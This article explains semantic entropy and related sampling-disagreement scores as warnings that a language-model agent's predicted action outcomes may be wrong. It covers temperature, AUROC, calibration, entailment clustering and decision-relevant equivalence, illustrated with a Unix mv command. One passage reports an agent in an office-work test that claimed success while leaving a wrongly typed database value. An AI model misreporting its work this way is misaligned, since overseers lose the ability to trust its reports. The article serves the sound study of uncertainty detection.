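# Semantic entropy and sampling disagreement as signs that a language model's outcome prediction is unreliable

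## Sampled predictions of what an action will do

An outcome prediction is a language model's statement of what will happen if someone takes a given action in a particular situation, such as what a terminal will print after a command, what page a website will show after a click, or how a customer will respond to an offer. A model can answer the same prompt many times, and its predictions often differ. Sampling disagreement is any measure of how much they differ. The best-known measure is semantic entropy, which captures how much the answers vary in meaning, regardless of wording. Researchers care about these measures because a wrong prediction usually reads as fluently as a right one, but a program can compute disagreement before the action happens and use it as a warning sign.

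### Why one prompt gives many answers

A language model assigns a probability to every next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, so for a fixed prompt the model defines a distribution over complete answers. Software produces one answer, called a sample, by drawing a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appending it to the text, and repeating until the answer ends.

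Temperature is a setting that reshapes the probabilities before each draw. The model gives every candidate token i a raw score z_i, and the software converts the scores with the formula

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature. At T = 1 the formula returns the model's own probabilities. Suppose these are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three candidate tokens. Lowering T to 0.5 squares each number and rescales, which gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Raising T to 2 takes square roots instead and gives about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At T = 0 the software always picks the top token.

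How often sampled predictions disagree depends on the sampling settings as well as the model. Lowering the temperature makes samples agree more often without adding any knowledge, so disagreement figures from different settings are hard to compare. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) sampled repeated runs at a temperature of 0.7 and noted that 1.0 is more usual. Callers can't always choose the temperature. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet silently ignores any temperature a caller sends.

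Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that even T = 0 does not guarantee identical answers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) attributes this mainly to servers processing many users' requests in batches of varying size. Batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and floating-point addition gives slightly different totals in different orders. When two tokens are nearly tied, this small difference can change which one the model picks. Because this variation comes from rounding, the resulting answers are not a proper set of samples from the model's distribution.

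### Agents that predict before they act

An agent is a system in which a language model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again. *Towards Reducible Uncertainty Modeling for Reliable Large Language Model Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes each turn as an action, an observation from the user or the environment, and a stored environment state on which the action and observation both depend. The actions it considers include costly bookings, database changes and irreversible commands. It is useful to know the observation before taking actions like these.

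A world model supplies that forecast. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, define a text world model as a function that takes the current state s_t and a candidate action a_t and returns a text describing the next state: ŝ_{t+1} = M(s_t, a_t). The function can be a prompted language model, a model trained for the purpose, or a program, and it can be the same model that chooses the actions. They observe that many agents still act without a world model; for example, a coding agent may patch a file without predicting how the change will affect the running program.

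Predicting an action's outcome first can also save computation. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) study agents that write machine-learning programs, where each trial requires training a model. They trained a small language model on about 500,000 logged runs to predict a program's terminal output from its code and a description of the data. On 1,700 new programs, the prediction matched the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the better of two much larger models that they prompted without further training. Those programs came from tasks included in the small model's training data. On three tasks that were not included, its match rate fell to 53.3%.

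So a good share of the predictions are wrong, and an agent that picks the most promising action may favor the wrong ones. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) gives an example from the board game Diplomacy. An agent sampled several candidate moves, used a language model to predict the board after each, and chose the move with the best predicted result. When the model knew every player's orders, the real gain grew with the number of candidates. In a second setting, the predicted gain kept growing with more candidates but the real gain did not, probably because the best of many noisy forecasts tends to be one that is too optimistic. An agent that plans this way needs some way to tell which predictions to distrust.

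### Ten answers about one command

Suppose an agent is about to run "mv reports archive", a Unix command that moves or renames the folder "reports". The agent's software first asks a model ten times what will happen. In six samples the folder ends up inside "archive", in three it is renamed "archive", and in one the command fails. No two answers have the same wording, so a program that compares strings would find ten different answers. Grouping them by meaning gives three clusters, of six, three and one. The agreement share, the fraction of samples in the largest cluster, is 0.6.

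The mv command can produce all three outcomes. If "archive" is an existing folder, mv puts "reports" inside it. If nothing called "archive" exists, mv renames "reports" to "archive". The command fails if "archive" is an ordinary file, or if it is a folder that already holds a non-empty folder called "reports".

The meaning of the six-three-one split depends on the prompt. If the prompt included a listing that shows "archive" as an empty folder, there is one correct answer, and four of the ten samples are wrong. If the prompt contained only the command, knowing how mv works isn't enough to determine the outcome, and the split might be a sensible guess about how file systems usually look. The tally is the same in both cases, so the central question about all measures of this kind is whether disagreement reveals a wrong forecast or only an unclear question.

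Samples can also disagree for other reasons. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes unclear input, gaps in knowledge and the randomness of the sampling itself. In many environments the outcome also depends partly on chance, though the outcome of mv hardly does once the file system is fully described. In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) give the example of a car about to change lanes when nobody has checked the blind spot. Sampled futures may differ because the present is unknown (there may already be a car in the blind spot) or because the future is random, and the variation alone does not distinguish the two.

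They add that a handful of samples can miss an unlikely outcome altogether. If the model assigns a 5% probability to the command failing, ten samples will contain no failure about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power), so agreement among ten samples doesn't show that the model is certain.

### What a warning is supposed to predict

The most obvious warning is that this particular prediction is wrong. This is easy to test by running the command on a copy of the file system and comparing the real output with the answer from the largest cluster. Ko and colleagues test their model this way. Because the same crash can be worded differently, they use another language model to judge whether the predicted and real outputs match, and its judgments agreed with human labels in 96.7% of cases.

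A different target is the model's whole distribution over outcomes. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, write p for that distribution and p* for the true one, and split total uncertainty into two parts:

CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

The left side is the cross-entropy, the model's average penalty for the probabilities it gives to what happens. H(p*) is the entropy of the true distribution, which no forecaster can remove. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the model error. It is zero when p equals p* and grows as p moves further from p*.

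If the mv split is an estimate of p and the prompt showed that "archive" is an empty folder, p* assigns all the probability to "inside archive", and the model error is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. The model error is zero if the prompt gave only the command and, among all the file systems where agents run it, 60% lead to a move inside, 30% to a renaming and 10% to a failure. The best single prediction will still be wrong 40% of the time, so a warning can be right that a prediction is unreliable even when the model has no error.

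Researchers seldom measure model error directly, because the true probability p* is unknown in real cases, where each command runs once, in one file system, and gives one result. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses small invented worlds in which p* can be calculated. A fixed rule decides each outcome from a full set of facts, a memo reveals only some of those facts to the model, and summing over the hidden ones gives the exact probability. For example, one imaginary research paper has a 0.860 chance of acceptance, so a model that reports 0.86 has no model error, even if the paper is rejected. It is not yet known how far results from these invented worlds apply to terminals and websites.

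Many studies of agents instead measure whether the agent's whole task will fail. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) defines uncertainty estimation for agents as estimating the probability that an entire run accomplishes its task. Bouchard and Chauhan compare a wide range of warning scores across five models and four sets of tool-use tasks, but they check the scores only against whether the run succeeded. They state that they do not measure uncertainty about observations. Oh and colleagues give that uncertainty its own term in their formula, separate from uncertainty about the choice of action, but they too expect a good overall score to predict the reward for the task.

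Task failure and prediction error can easily occur without each other. An agent may predict that mv will rename a folder to "archive", see that the folder has landed inside an existing "archive" folder instead, and still complete the task by moving it back. It may also predict the rename correctly but fail the task because the user wanted a copy. A score's good record on task failure is therefore rather weak evidence that it can flag a wrong outcome prediction.

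### How researchers grade a warning

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the chance that a score ranks a random wrong prediction as more uncertain than a random right one. For example, the score could be the share of a prediction's samples that fall outside its largest cluster. Suppose that, among five outcome predictions, the two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.4, and the three right ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Pairing each wrong prediction with each right one makes six pairs, and the wrong one has the higher score in five of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5). The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

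*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tracks web-research agents through long tasks. The confidence that an agent stated at its last step predicted success or failure with a mean AUROC of 0.85, but halfway through the task no signal tracked did better than 0.60. The paper attributes much of this to agents switching from one line of search to another, since doubt about an abandoned line has little bearing on the final answer. AUROC figures from small samples also call for caution. Bouchard and Chauhan had between 50 and 200 tasks in each set, and their 95% intervals typically extended 0.10 to either side, which is too wide to rank most scores reliably.

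AUROC depends only on how predictions are ranked by confidence. Confidence is calibrated if a fraction p of the predictions with confidence p are correct. Suppose twenty predictions each have an agreement share of 0.6, treated as their confidence. Calibration would require twelve to be correct, so if only eight are, the confidence is too high by 0.2. If another thirty predictions have a share of 0.9 and 27 are correct, that group has no gap. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size, which here is (20 × 0.2 + 30 × 0) / 50 = 0.08.

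Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a calibrated score can still be useless. If every prediction from Ko and colleagues' model were given a confidence of 0.779, the model's accuracy on their test programs, calibration on those programs would be perfect, but AUROC would be 0.5 because every pair would be tied. Lin and colleagues also show that calibration at each step does not carry over to the whole task. For example, if both steps of a two-step task succeed when the same coin lands heads, a confidence of 0.5 is calibrated for each step. Multiplying the two confidences gives 0.25, but the task succeeds half the time.

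Selective prediction comes closest to how an agent would use a score. The system answers only when the score passes a threshold, and researchers report accuracy on those answers together with the share of cases answered. Suppose 70 of 100 predictions are right. Answering only when the agreement share is at least 0.8 might leave 50 predictions, 45 of them right. Accuracy would rise from 70% to 90%, but half the cases would go unanswered.

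Ko and colleagues build a gate on this principle, a rule that uses a score to decide what the agent does next. Their score is the probability of the first output token, which indicates the type of error or its absence, so it requires no repeated sampling. When the score is low, the agent actually runs the program. The gate cut the time spent running programs by 30 to 40% while keeping the quality of the final solutions roughly the same. In a separate comparison under one search method, it reached a similar final result with 19% less running time than a gate that skipped runs at random, so the score seems to identify runs worth skipping.

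A gate that requires an agreement share of at least 0.8 would stop the mv command whichever prompt the model received. If the prompt held only the command, the agent should check whether "archive" exists, which takes a few milliseconds. If the prompt already included the listing, checking again adds nothing, and the agent would do better to try the command on a copy.

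## Semantic entropy and how it is computed

Sampling several answers from a language model and taking a majority vote is a popular way to improve accuracy, and the vote count is also informative. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) prompted models to write out their reasoning before answering. They sampled 40 chains of reasoning per question and kept the most common answer. They expected correct chains to reach the same answer by different routes and faulty chains to reach a variety of answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%.

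Wang and colleagues also found that the share of chains behind the winning answer was highly correlated with accuracy, and they suggested treating a low share as a sign of uncertainty. Counting votes was easy because each chain ended in a short answer that a program could extract. They noted that open-ended text would first require a way to decide whether two answers agree. Some outcome predictions avoid this problem because software can prompt the model to say only whether a command will succeed, then count the yeses. Semantic entropy is a method for handling predictions that describe what will happen in free text, where the problem remains.

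The agreement share also ignores how the minority divides. The ten mv samples split 6-3-1. If the last four had each predicted something different, the share would still be 0.6, though the predictions would be more scattered. Entropy takes the whole split into account:

H = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of samples in cluster i. It is zero when all samples agree, and it grows as they spread over more clusters or spread more evenly. The 6-3-1 split has an entropy of 1.30 bits, and a 6-1-1-1-1 split has 1.77.

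### Grouping answers by meaning

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy. The method has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same prompt, typically ten.
2. Put two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other, meaning that if either one is true, the other must be true as well.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster.
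4. Compute the entropy of the cluster totals.

Entailment has to hold in both directions because a one-way test would merge different outcomes. For example, "the folder is now inside archive" and "the folder is now called archive" both entail "the folder is no longer at its old path". Kuhn and colleagues tested entailment with DeBERTa-large, a small language model trained to label pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neither. They put the question in front of each answer because an answer like "Paris" entails nothing without it. Ten answers make 45 pairs, but the program compares each new answer with only one member of each existing cluster, on the assumption that an answer that matches one member matches the others too.

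For a prompt x and a cluster c of answers s, the definition is

p(c | x) = Σ_{s ∈ c} p(s | x)

SE(x) = −Σ_c p(c | x) log p(c | x)

Nobody can list every answer a model might give, so software has to estimate p(c | x) from the samples. The simplest estimate is the fraction of samples in the cluster. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) call the resulting entropy discrete semantic entropy in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, and it works with any model that returns text. The ten mv predictions are ten different strings, so their entropy before clustering is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten samples. After clustering it is (0.6 × 0.74) + (0.3 × 1.74) + (0.1 × 3.32), or about 1.30 bits, so about 60% of the original entropy came from differences in wording.

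The other version uses the token probabilities. Long answers have low probabilities because more terms are multiplied together, so Farquhar and colleagues take the geometric mean of each answer's token probabilities, which is called length normalization. These averages can add up to more than one, so the program divides each cluster's total by the total for all clusters. If each "inside" answer scored 0.5, each "renamed" answer 0.4 and the failure 0.2, the cluster totals would be 3.0, 1.2 and 0.2. The shares would be 0.68, 0.27 and 0.05, and the entropy would be 1.09 bits. Farquhar and colleagues admit that length normalization has little theoretical justification. In their tests, the two versions performed about equally well.

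The 2023 paper estimated semantic entropy differently, as the plain average of −log p(c | x) over the clusters found. This gives a cluster with one sample as much weight as a cluster with six, and would give 1.93 bits for the mv split. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, called this estimator improper and got better results by weighting each cluster by its estimated probability, as the definition requires.

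### The founding experiments

Kuhn and colleagues tested their method on OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions from TriviaQA, which the models answered from memory, and about 8,000 from CoQA, which came with a passage. An answer counted as correct if its wording overlapped enough with the reference answer. With the largest model, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. It beat ordinary entropy over token sequences and the average word overlap between samples. It also beat p(True), a method that shows the model its own sampled answers and measures the probability it assigns to a proposed answer being true.

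The number of clusters alone also predicted fairly well whether the model answered correctly. On TriviaQA, it had an AUROC of 0.79, with an average of 3.89 clusters for questions the model got wrong and 1.89 for those it got right. On CoQA, where most questions produced only one or two clusters, the AUROC was 0.66.

The 2024 *Nature* paper tested six models on five question sets, giving 30 combinations. The models were versions of LLaMA 2 Chat, Falcon Instruct and Mistral Instruct with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The questions came from trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and maths word problems. Some questions come with passages, which Farquhar and colleagues withheld because the models made too few mistakes with the passages available. GPT-3.5 judged entailment and GPT-4 marked the answers. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy over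 token sequences, 0.698 for p(True) and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' internal states to predict whether an answer was correct.

The paper's method is meant to detect only "confabulations", which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked what the drug sotorasib targets, a model may name the right variant of a protein in one sample and a wrong variant in the next. The definition excludes misconceptions learned from training data, systematic failures of reasoning and falsehoods produced in pursuit of a reward. Farquhar said in a University of Oxford announcement (2024) that the method "won't catch" mistakes that a model makes consistently.

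The AUROC figures still count every wrong answer, including those the model gives consistently, so Farquhar and colleagues present them as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. An agent about to run a command needs warning of both confabulations and consistent errors, so 0.790 is the relevant figure for it.

### Sample size

Entropy computed from a small sample is usually too low because the sample misses some meanings. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, measured this error on five models and four question sets. They compared the counting version with ten samples to the token-probability version with 100, which they treated as the true value. The counting version was too low on average. Its mean squared error was between 0.09 and 0.68 on HotpotQA, where each question has one right answer,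 and between 1.64 and 2.04 on BioASQ, a biomedical set in which a question can have up to 15 reference answers. An action with many possible outcomes is probably closer to the BioASQ case.

McCabe and colleagues borrow a correction from ecologists, who need to estimate how many species a survey has missed. It starts from the number of clusters that contain exactly one sample, f₁. The estimated probability of everything not yet seen, which *SENECA* (2026) calls the missing mass, is f₁/n for n samples. In the mv example one cluster in three is a singleton, so the missing mass is 1/10. The corrected entropy is

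H = −Σ_i q_i log₂ q_i / (1 − (1 − q_i)^n), with q_i = (1 − f₁/n) p_i

The correction lowers each cluster's share to leave some probability for unseen outcomes, and the denominator is the chance that n samples would include the cluster. Rare clusters gain the most weight because, for each one found, the sample probably missed others. The estimated entropy of the mv split rises from 1.30 to 1.53 bits.

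The paper's variant also uses the similarity between answers, and it cut the error on BioASQ to between 0.69 and 0.83. Two estimates of the number of possible meanings, made without using entropy, flagged wrong answers better than all but one of the other text-only methods in the comparison. But if all ten samples fall into one cluster, there are no singletons, and the ecologists' formula still returns zero.

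Another remedy is to search for different answers instead of relying on random sampling to produce them. Aichberger and colleagues' method starts from one answer and uses an entailment model to find the tokens that matter most to its meaning. In "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity", changing "proposed" to "introduced" keeps the meaning, but changing "Einstein" does not. The method replaces an important token with one that would change the meaning and still has a fairly high probability under the language model. The model then generates the rest of the answer from that token.

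The search finds unusual answers more often than ordinary sampling would, so the method weights each answer in proportion to p/q, its probability under the model divided by its probability under the search. If the search produced a failure of mv half the time and the model would predict one 5% of the time, each failure would count as a tenth of a sample. Aichberger and colleagues report that the method detects errors better than ordinary sampling on several question-answering tasks, with less computation. However, it requires token probabilities and a way to make the model continue from a chosen token, which many commercial services do not offer.

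### Temperature

Kuhn and colleagues got their best results on TriviaQA at a temperature of 0.5. Higher temperatures made the samples more varied but less accurate. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at 1 and marked a separate answer, generated at 0.1, as right or wrong. Low temperatures can hide errors. With Mistral models, *HACK* (2025) found more hallucinations (fabricated answers) that looked certain under semantic entropy at 0.5 than at 1.

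According to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025), OpenAI's service and similar software typically report token probabilities for a temperature of 1, whatever temperature they used to draw the sample. With such software, the token-probability version of semantic entropy mixes two distributions when it weights samples drawn at a temperature of 0.5 by the reported probabilities. The counting version avoids this because it describes only the distribution that produced the samples.

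### Deciding whether two answers match

Clustering errors affect the score. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 generations by hand and found that their entailment model was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Even a correct entailment judgment can still lead to a poor score. LLaMA 2 was asked when BSkyB's digital service was launched, and it sometimes gave the exact date and sometimes only the year. The year does not entail the date, so the program put them in separate clusters and flagged an answer that was probably fine.

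Outcome predictions can easily run into the same problem. If two of the six "inside" predictions add that mv will print nothing, two-way entailment fails between them and the other four. The split becomes 4-3-2-1, and the entropy rises from 1.30 to 1.85 bits, even though all six still agree about where the folder goes. Whether the extra detail should count depends on what the agent will do with the prediction.

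Long answers contain many statements, so ten descriptions of a web page could agree on nearly everything and still form ten clusters. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split each biography written by GPT-4 into factual claims and had a model write six questions that each claim might answer. They sampled three new answers to each question, computed the entropy of those answers together with the original claim, and averaged over the questions.

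They also loosened the matching rule, so that two answers matched if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. On 150 claims about 21 people, 45 of them false, the method did better than p(True) and than asking the model whether the claim was likely to be true. Each biography contained about seven claims and required roughly 130 extra answers.

### Measuring degrees of similarity

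Because it relies on clustering, semantic entropy has to treat any two answers as either identical or completely different in meaning, even when they differ only in degree. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, give the example of temperatures described as "extremely high", "somewhat high" and "moderate". Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), who study semantic entropy as a signal for training models in *Why Semantic Entropy Fails*, similarly object that it treats every disagreement as equally severe because it depends only on the size of the clusters.

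Several methods replace the clusters with a table of similarities. The program gives each pair of answers a number from 0 to 1, using an entailment model or a comparison of embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). It then summarizes the whole table. Kernel language entropy, which *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) describes as a soft version of semantic entropy, and the closely related von Neumann entropy both belong to this family. For n answers with similarity table K, von Neumann entropy is

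H = −Σ_i λ_i log λ_i

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of K/n. They add up to one and play the role of the cluster shares. If every similarity is exactly 0 or 1, the eigenvalues for the mv example are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is 1.30 bits as before. If the "inside" and "renamed" predictions have a similarity of 0.5, the eigenvalues become 0.71, 0.19 and 0.10, and the entropy falls to 1.14 bits.

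Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, found that among methods that need only a model's text, those that measure similarity between answers did best on average, most clearly for long outputs. Using two models whose token probabilities they could read, they scored each method from 0 (no better than rejecting answers at random) to 1 (as good as a perfect ranking). For outputs of one or two characters, semantic entropy and a method that sums each answer's similarity to the others both scored 0.64. For outputs of more than 210 characters, semantic entropy scored 0.44 and the similarity method 0.63.

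Walha and colleagues compared AUROC figures on newer models, as did Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*. Both sets of results favor the graded versions, but by very uneven margins:

| Model and questions | Semantic entropy | Graded version | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, TriviaQA | 0.85 | 0.86 | Walha and colleagues |
| Phi-4, Natural Questions | 0.76 | 0.83 | Walha and colleagues |
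| LLaMA 4 Maverick, TriviaQA | 0.72 | 0.72 | Walha and colleagues |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick, Natural Questions | 0.70 | 0.72 | Walha and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4, AmbigQA | 0.62 | 0.63 | Pawar and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4, SQuAD | 0.48 | 0.55 | Pawar and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4, financial summaries | 0.49 | 0.75 | Pawar and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4, handwritten cheques | 0.50 | 0.77 | Pawar and colleagues |

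The graded version is kernel language entropy in the first four rows and von Neumann entropy in the rest. Walha and colleagues got a higher figure, 0.92 for Phi-4 on TriviaQA, with their own method. It first rewrites the question in up to ten clarified forms and samples ten answers to each, so it can use ten times as many answers as the methods in the table.

### Simple counts and newer models

Meaning-based clustering may be unnecessary when answers are short and structured. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) sampled five answers to each of 130 prompts from four models. The prompts were maths problems, multiple-choice questions and instructions with a checkable constraint, such as returning valid JSON. A program extracted the final number or letter, or checked the constraint, and computed the entropy of the results, which the paper calls answer instability.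 Answer instability had an AUROC of 0.799 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.750 with Claude Haiku 4.5, almost exactly the same as semantic entropy.

This is weaker evidence against clustering than it looks, because the semantic entropy in that comparison also grouped answers by exact match, which the authors acknowledge makes the two scores functionally equivalent. The result supports skipping the entailment model when an agent predicts an exit code or a yes-or-no outcome. It does not show how well a simple count would work on free descriptions, where nearly every string is different.

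Pawar and colleagues got more worrying results with GPT-5.4. Standard semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62 on seven sets of questions, so it was sometimes no better than guessing. Correcting for unseen meanings barely helped. Semantic entropy performed poorly mainly because hallucinated answers often agreed with each other. Depending on the question set, between 39% and 99% of the queries with hallucinated answers produced a single cluster, which gives a semantic entropy of zero.

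The evidence is mixed on whether semantic entropy stops working as models improve. The drop from Phi-4 to the much larger LLaMA 4 Maverick suggests that it does, but in the 2024 paper the AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. Pawar and colleagues used different questions, at most 200 per set, and they caution that their results don't establish an effect of model capability. Some of their questions came with the source text, which Farquhar and colleagues had deliberately withheld.

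The clustering rule probably also accounts for part of the failure. Pawar and colleagues merged answers whose embeddings were similar enough, instead of testing entailment, so two financial summaries that differ in one figure can end up in the same cluster. Von Neumann entropy, computed from the same similarities without a cutoff, scored 0.75 on the financial summaries and 0.77 on the cheques, so the samples contained useful disagreement that the clustering had discarded.

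## When two predicted outcomes count as the same

Every score in the last section depends on a rule for comparing two answers, and improving that rule can help more than changing the formula. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) kept several published formulas and replaced only the comparison. They trained a small model to give two answers similar embeddings when both answer the question with the same fact. The average AUROC of semantic entropy over 18 combinations of models and question sets rose from 0.61 to 0.73. The best score with the new comparison reached 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the best score without it.

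Grouping answers by meaning suits questions with one correct answer. An outcome prediction, however, describes a situation in which the agent will have to act, so two predicted outcomes should count as the same if the agent should do the same thing in both. Grouping them by meaning often separates outcomes that call for the same decision and sometimes merges outcomes that call for different ones.

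### Why meaning is the wrong test

Suppose an agent is about to press "Place order" on a website. One sample predicts a confirmation page with an order number, and another predicts a banner with a thank-you message saying that an email will follow. Neither description entails the other, so semantic entropy puts them in separate clusters, even though the agent would do the same thing next in either case.

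Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, describe an extreme case in which a model is certain of an answer and of many facts that support it, but mentions different facts each time. Few of its answers entail each other, so semantic entropy is about as high as if the model did not know the answer. A difference in length alone can have a similar effect. When Hoche and colleagues paired short and long versions of the same correct answer, an entailment model gave the pairs an average similarity of only 0.29.

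The opposite mistake, counting different outcomes as the same, is more dangerous. "The money goes to account 30714417" and "the money goes to account 30714471" are nearly the same text, as are "the old backups will be deleted" and "the old backups will not be deleted". Hoche and colleagues changed only the key fact in correct answers, and a general-purpose embedding model still gave the contradictory pairs an average similarity of 0.91. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) also describes common text encoders as insensitive to negation.

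In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited a filter in a working agent system that compared embeddings to check whether a rewritten instruction still meant the same as the original. The filter caught none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" left a similarity of 0.96, and the filter flags a rewrite only below 0.60. It did worst on changed quantities and on "must" weakened to "should". An entailment model did better on one set of rewrites, with an AUROC of 0.83, but scored 0.53 on a set written separately. The test sets were small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but no rewrite came close to triggering the filter.

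A careful reader would tell all these pairs apart, so the failures come from the tools, not from the idea of comparing meanings. In other cases, even a perfect reader couldn't tell two outcomes apart from their descriptions. *OfficePrism* (2026), a test of agents on office work, includes a run in which the agent chose the right mail account, called the right tool and reported success, but the database ended up with a value of the wrong data type. "The account has been updated" fairly describes both the correct result and the faulty one. In *STAGE-Claw* (2026), an agent wrote appointments to a calendar file without creating any events in the calendar application. A prediction that "the appointments are saved" would fit both this outcome and the correct one, although only the correct one produces a reminder.

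### Equivalence for a decision

The alternative is decision-relevant equivalence, a rule that treats two outcomes as the same when they call for the same decision. Let A be the set of choices open to the agent, and let L(a, o) be the cost of choice a if outcome o occurs. The best choice for an outcome is

a*(o) = argmin_{a ∈ A} L(a, o)

and two outcomes o₁ and o₂ are equivalent if a*(o₁) = a*(o₂). A fixed rule has to break ties, because otherwise an outcome with two equally good choices could match two outcomes that don't match each other.

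A second version compares costs. Two outcomes are equivalent within a tolerance ε if

|L(a, o₁) − L(a, o₂)| < ε for every a in A

Both versions resemble rules used in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, to merge similar states and make planning easier. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes a rule that groups states with the same best action. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) describes one that groups states when the long-run value of every action differs between them by at most ε. A predicted outcome is a predicted next state, so these rules apply directly.

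The best-choice version is easier to use because the agent needs to know only what it would do. However, it treats a nuisance and a disaster as the same outcome if the agent would stop for either. The tolerance version distinguishes them, but someone has to put numbers on the losses.

The tolerance also limits how much the agent can lose by ignoring a difference. If the agent picks the best choice for o₂ and o₁ happens instead, it loses less than 2ε relative to the best choice for o₁. Losses can add up over many steps, and Abel and colleagues prove a bound of 2ε/(1 − γ)² on the total, where γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9 the bound is 200ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 10 in total, so the bound is uninformative once ε reaches 0.05.

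### The mv command under two decisions

Consider the mv predictions again, with six samples for "inside", three for "renamed" and one for a failure.

Suppose the agent is deciding whether to run the command, and the decision depends only on whether files will be lost. None of the three outcomes involves losing files, so running the command is the best choice under all of them. The ten samples therefore form one cluster, and the entropy is 0.

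Now suppose the next step of the plan reads the files in archive/reports, and the agent can either go straight on or stop and look first. Going on works only if the folder is inside "archive". After a renaming, the files are in "archive" itself. After a failure they are still at the old path. The renamed and failed samples therefore merge, the split is 6 to 4, and the entropy is

−(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4) = 0.97 bits

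The result depends on which choices the agent has. If the agent could also choose to read from "archive" or from the old path, each outcome would have its own best choice, and the split would again be 6-3-1, with the original entropy of 1.30 bits.

Entropy fell in both of the coarser cases, and it could not have risen. When a program merges small clusters into larger ones, the old entropy splits exactly into two parts:

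H(small clusters) = H(large clusters) + Σ_j P_j H_j

Here P_j is the share of samples in large cluster j, and H_j is the entropy of the small clusters inside it. Entropy is never negative, so the entropy across the large clusters can't exceed the entropy across the small ones. In the 6-4 split, the cluster of four contains a 3-1 split, which has an entropy of 0.81 bits. It contributes 0.4 × 0.81, or 0.32 bits, which matches the difference between 1.30 and 0.97 up to rounding.

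Kuhn and colleagues give an example of a merger that anyone would accept. A model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, and merging the first two lowers the entropy from 0.94 to 0.33 (in natural logarithms). But merging "Paris" with "London" would also lower it. Low entropy is therefore no evidence that the clustering rule is good, and an entropy threshold that works with one rule can't be reused with another. Researchers have to compare rules by how well the resulting scores identify the predictions that lead to bad decisions.

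### Tolerances and unstable clusters

Clustering treats sameness as transitive: if one answer matches a second and the second matches a third, the first matches the third. The best-choice rule has this property once ties are settled, but the tolerance rule does not.

Suppose ten samples predict the fee that a website will charge after a click. Three predict $10, four predict $14 and three predict $18, and the agent treats differences below $5 as unimportant. Then $10 matches $14 and $14 matches $18, but $10 does not match $18. Semantic entropy software typically compares each new answer with the first member of each cluster, so the result depends on the order of the samples. If a $14 answer comes first, all the others join it and the entropy is 0. If a $10 answer comes first, the $18 answers form their own cluster, and the 7-3 split has an entropy of 0.88 bits. The agent might go ahead in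 the first case and stop in the second.

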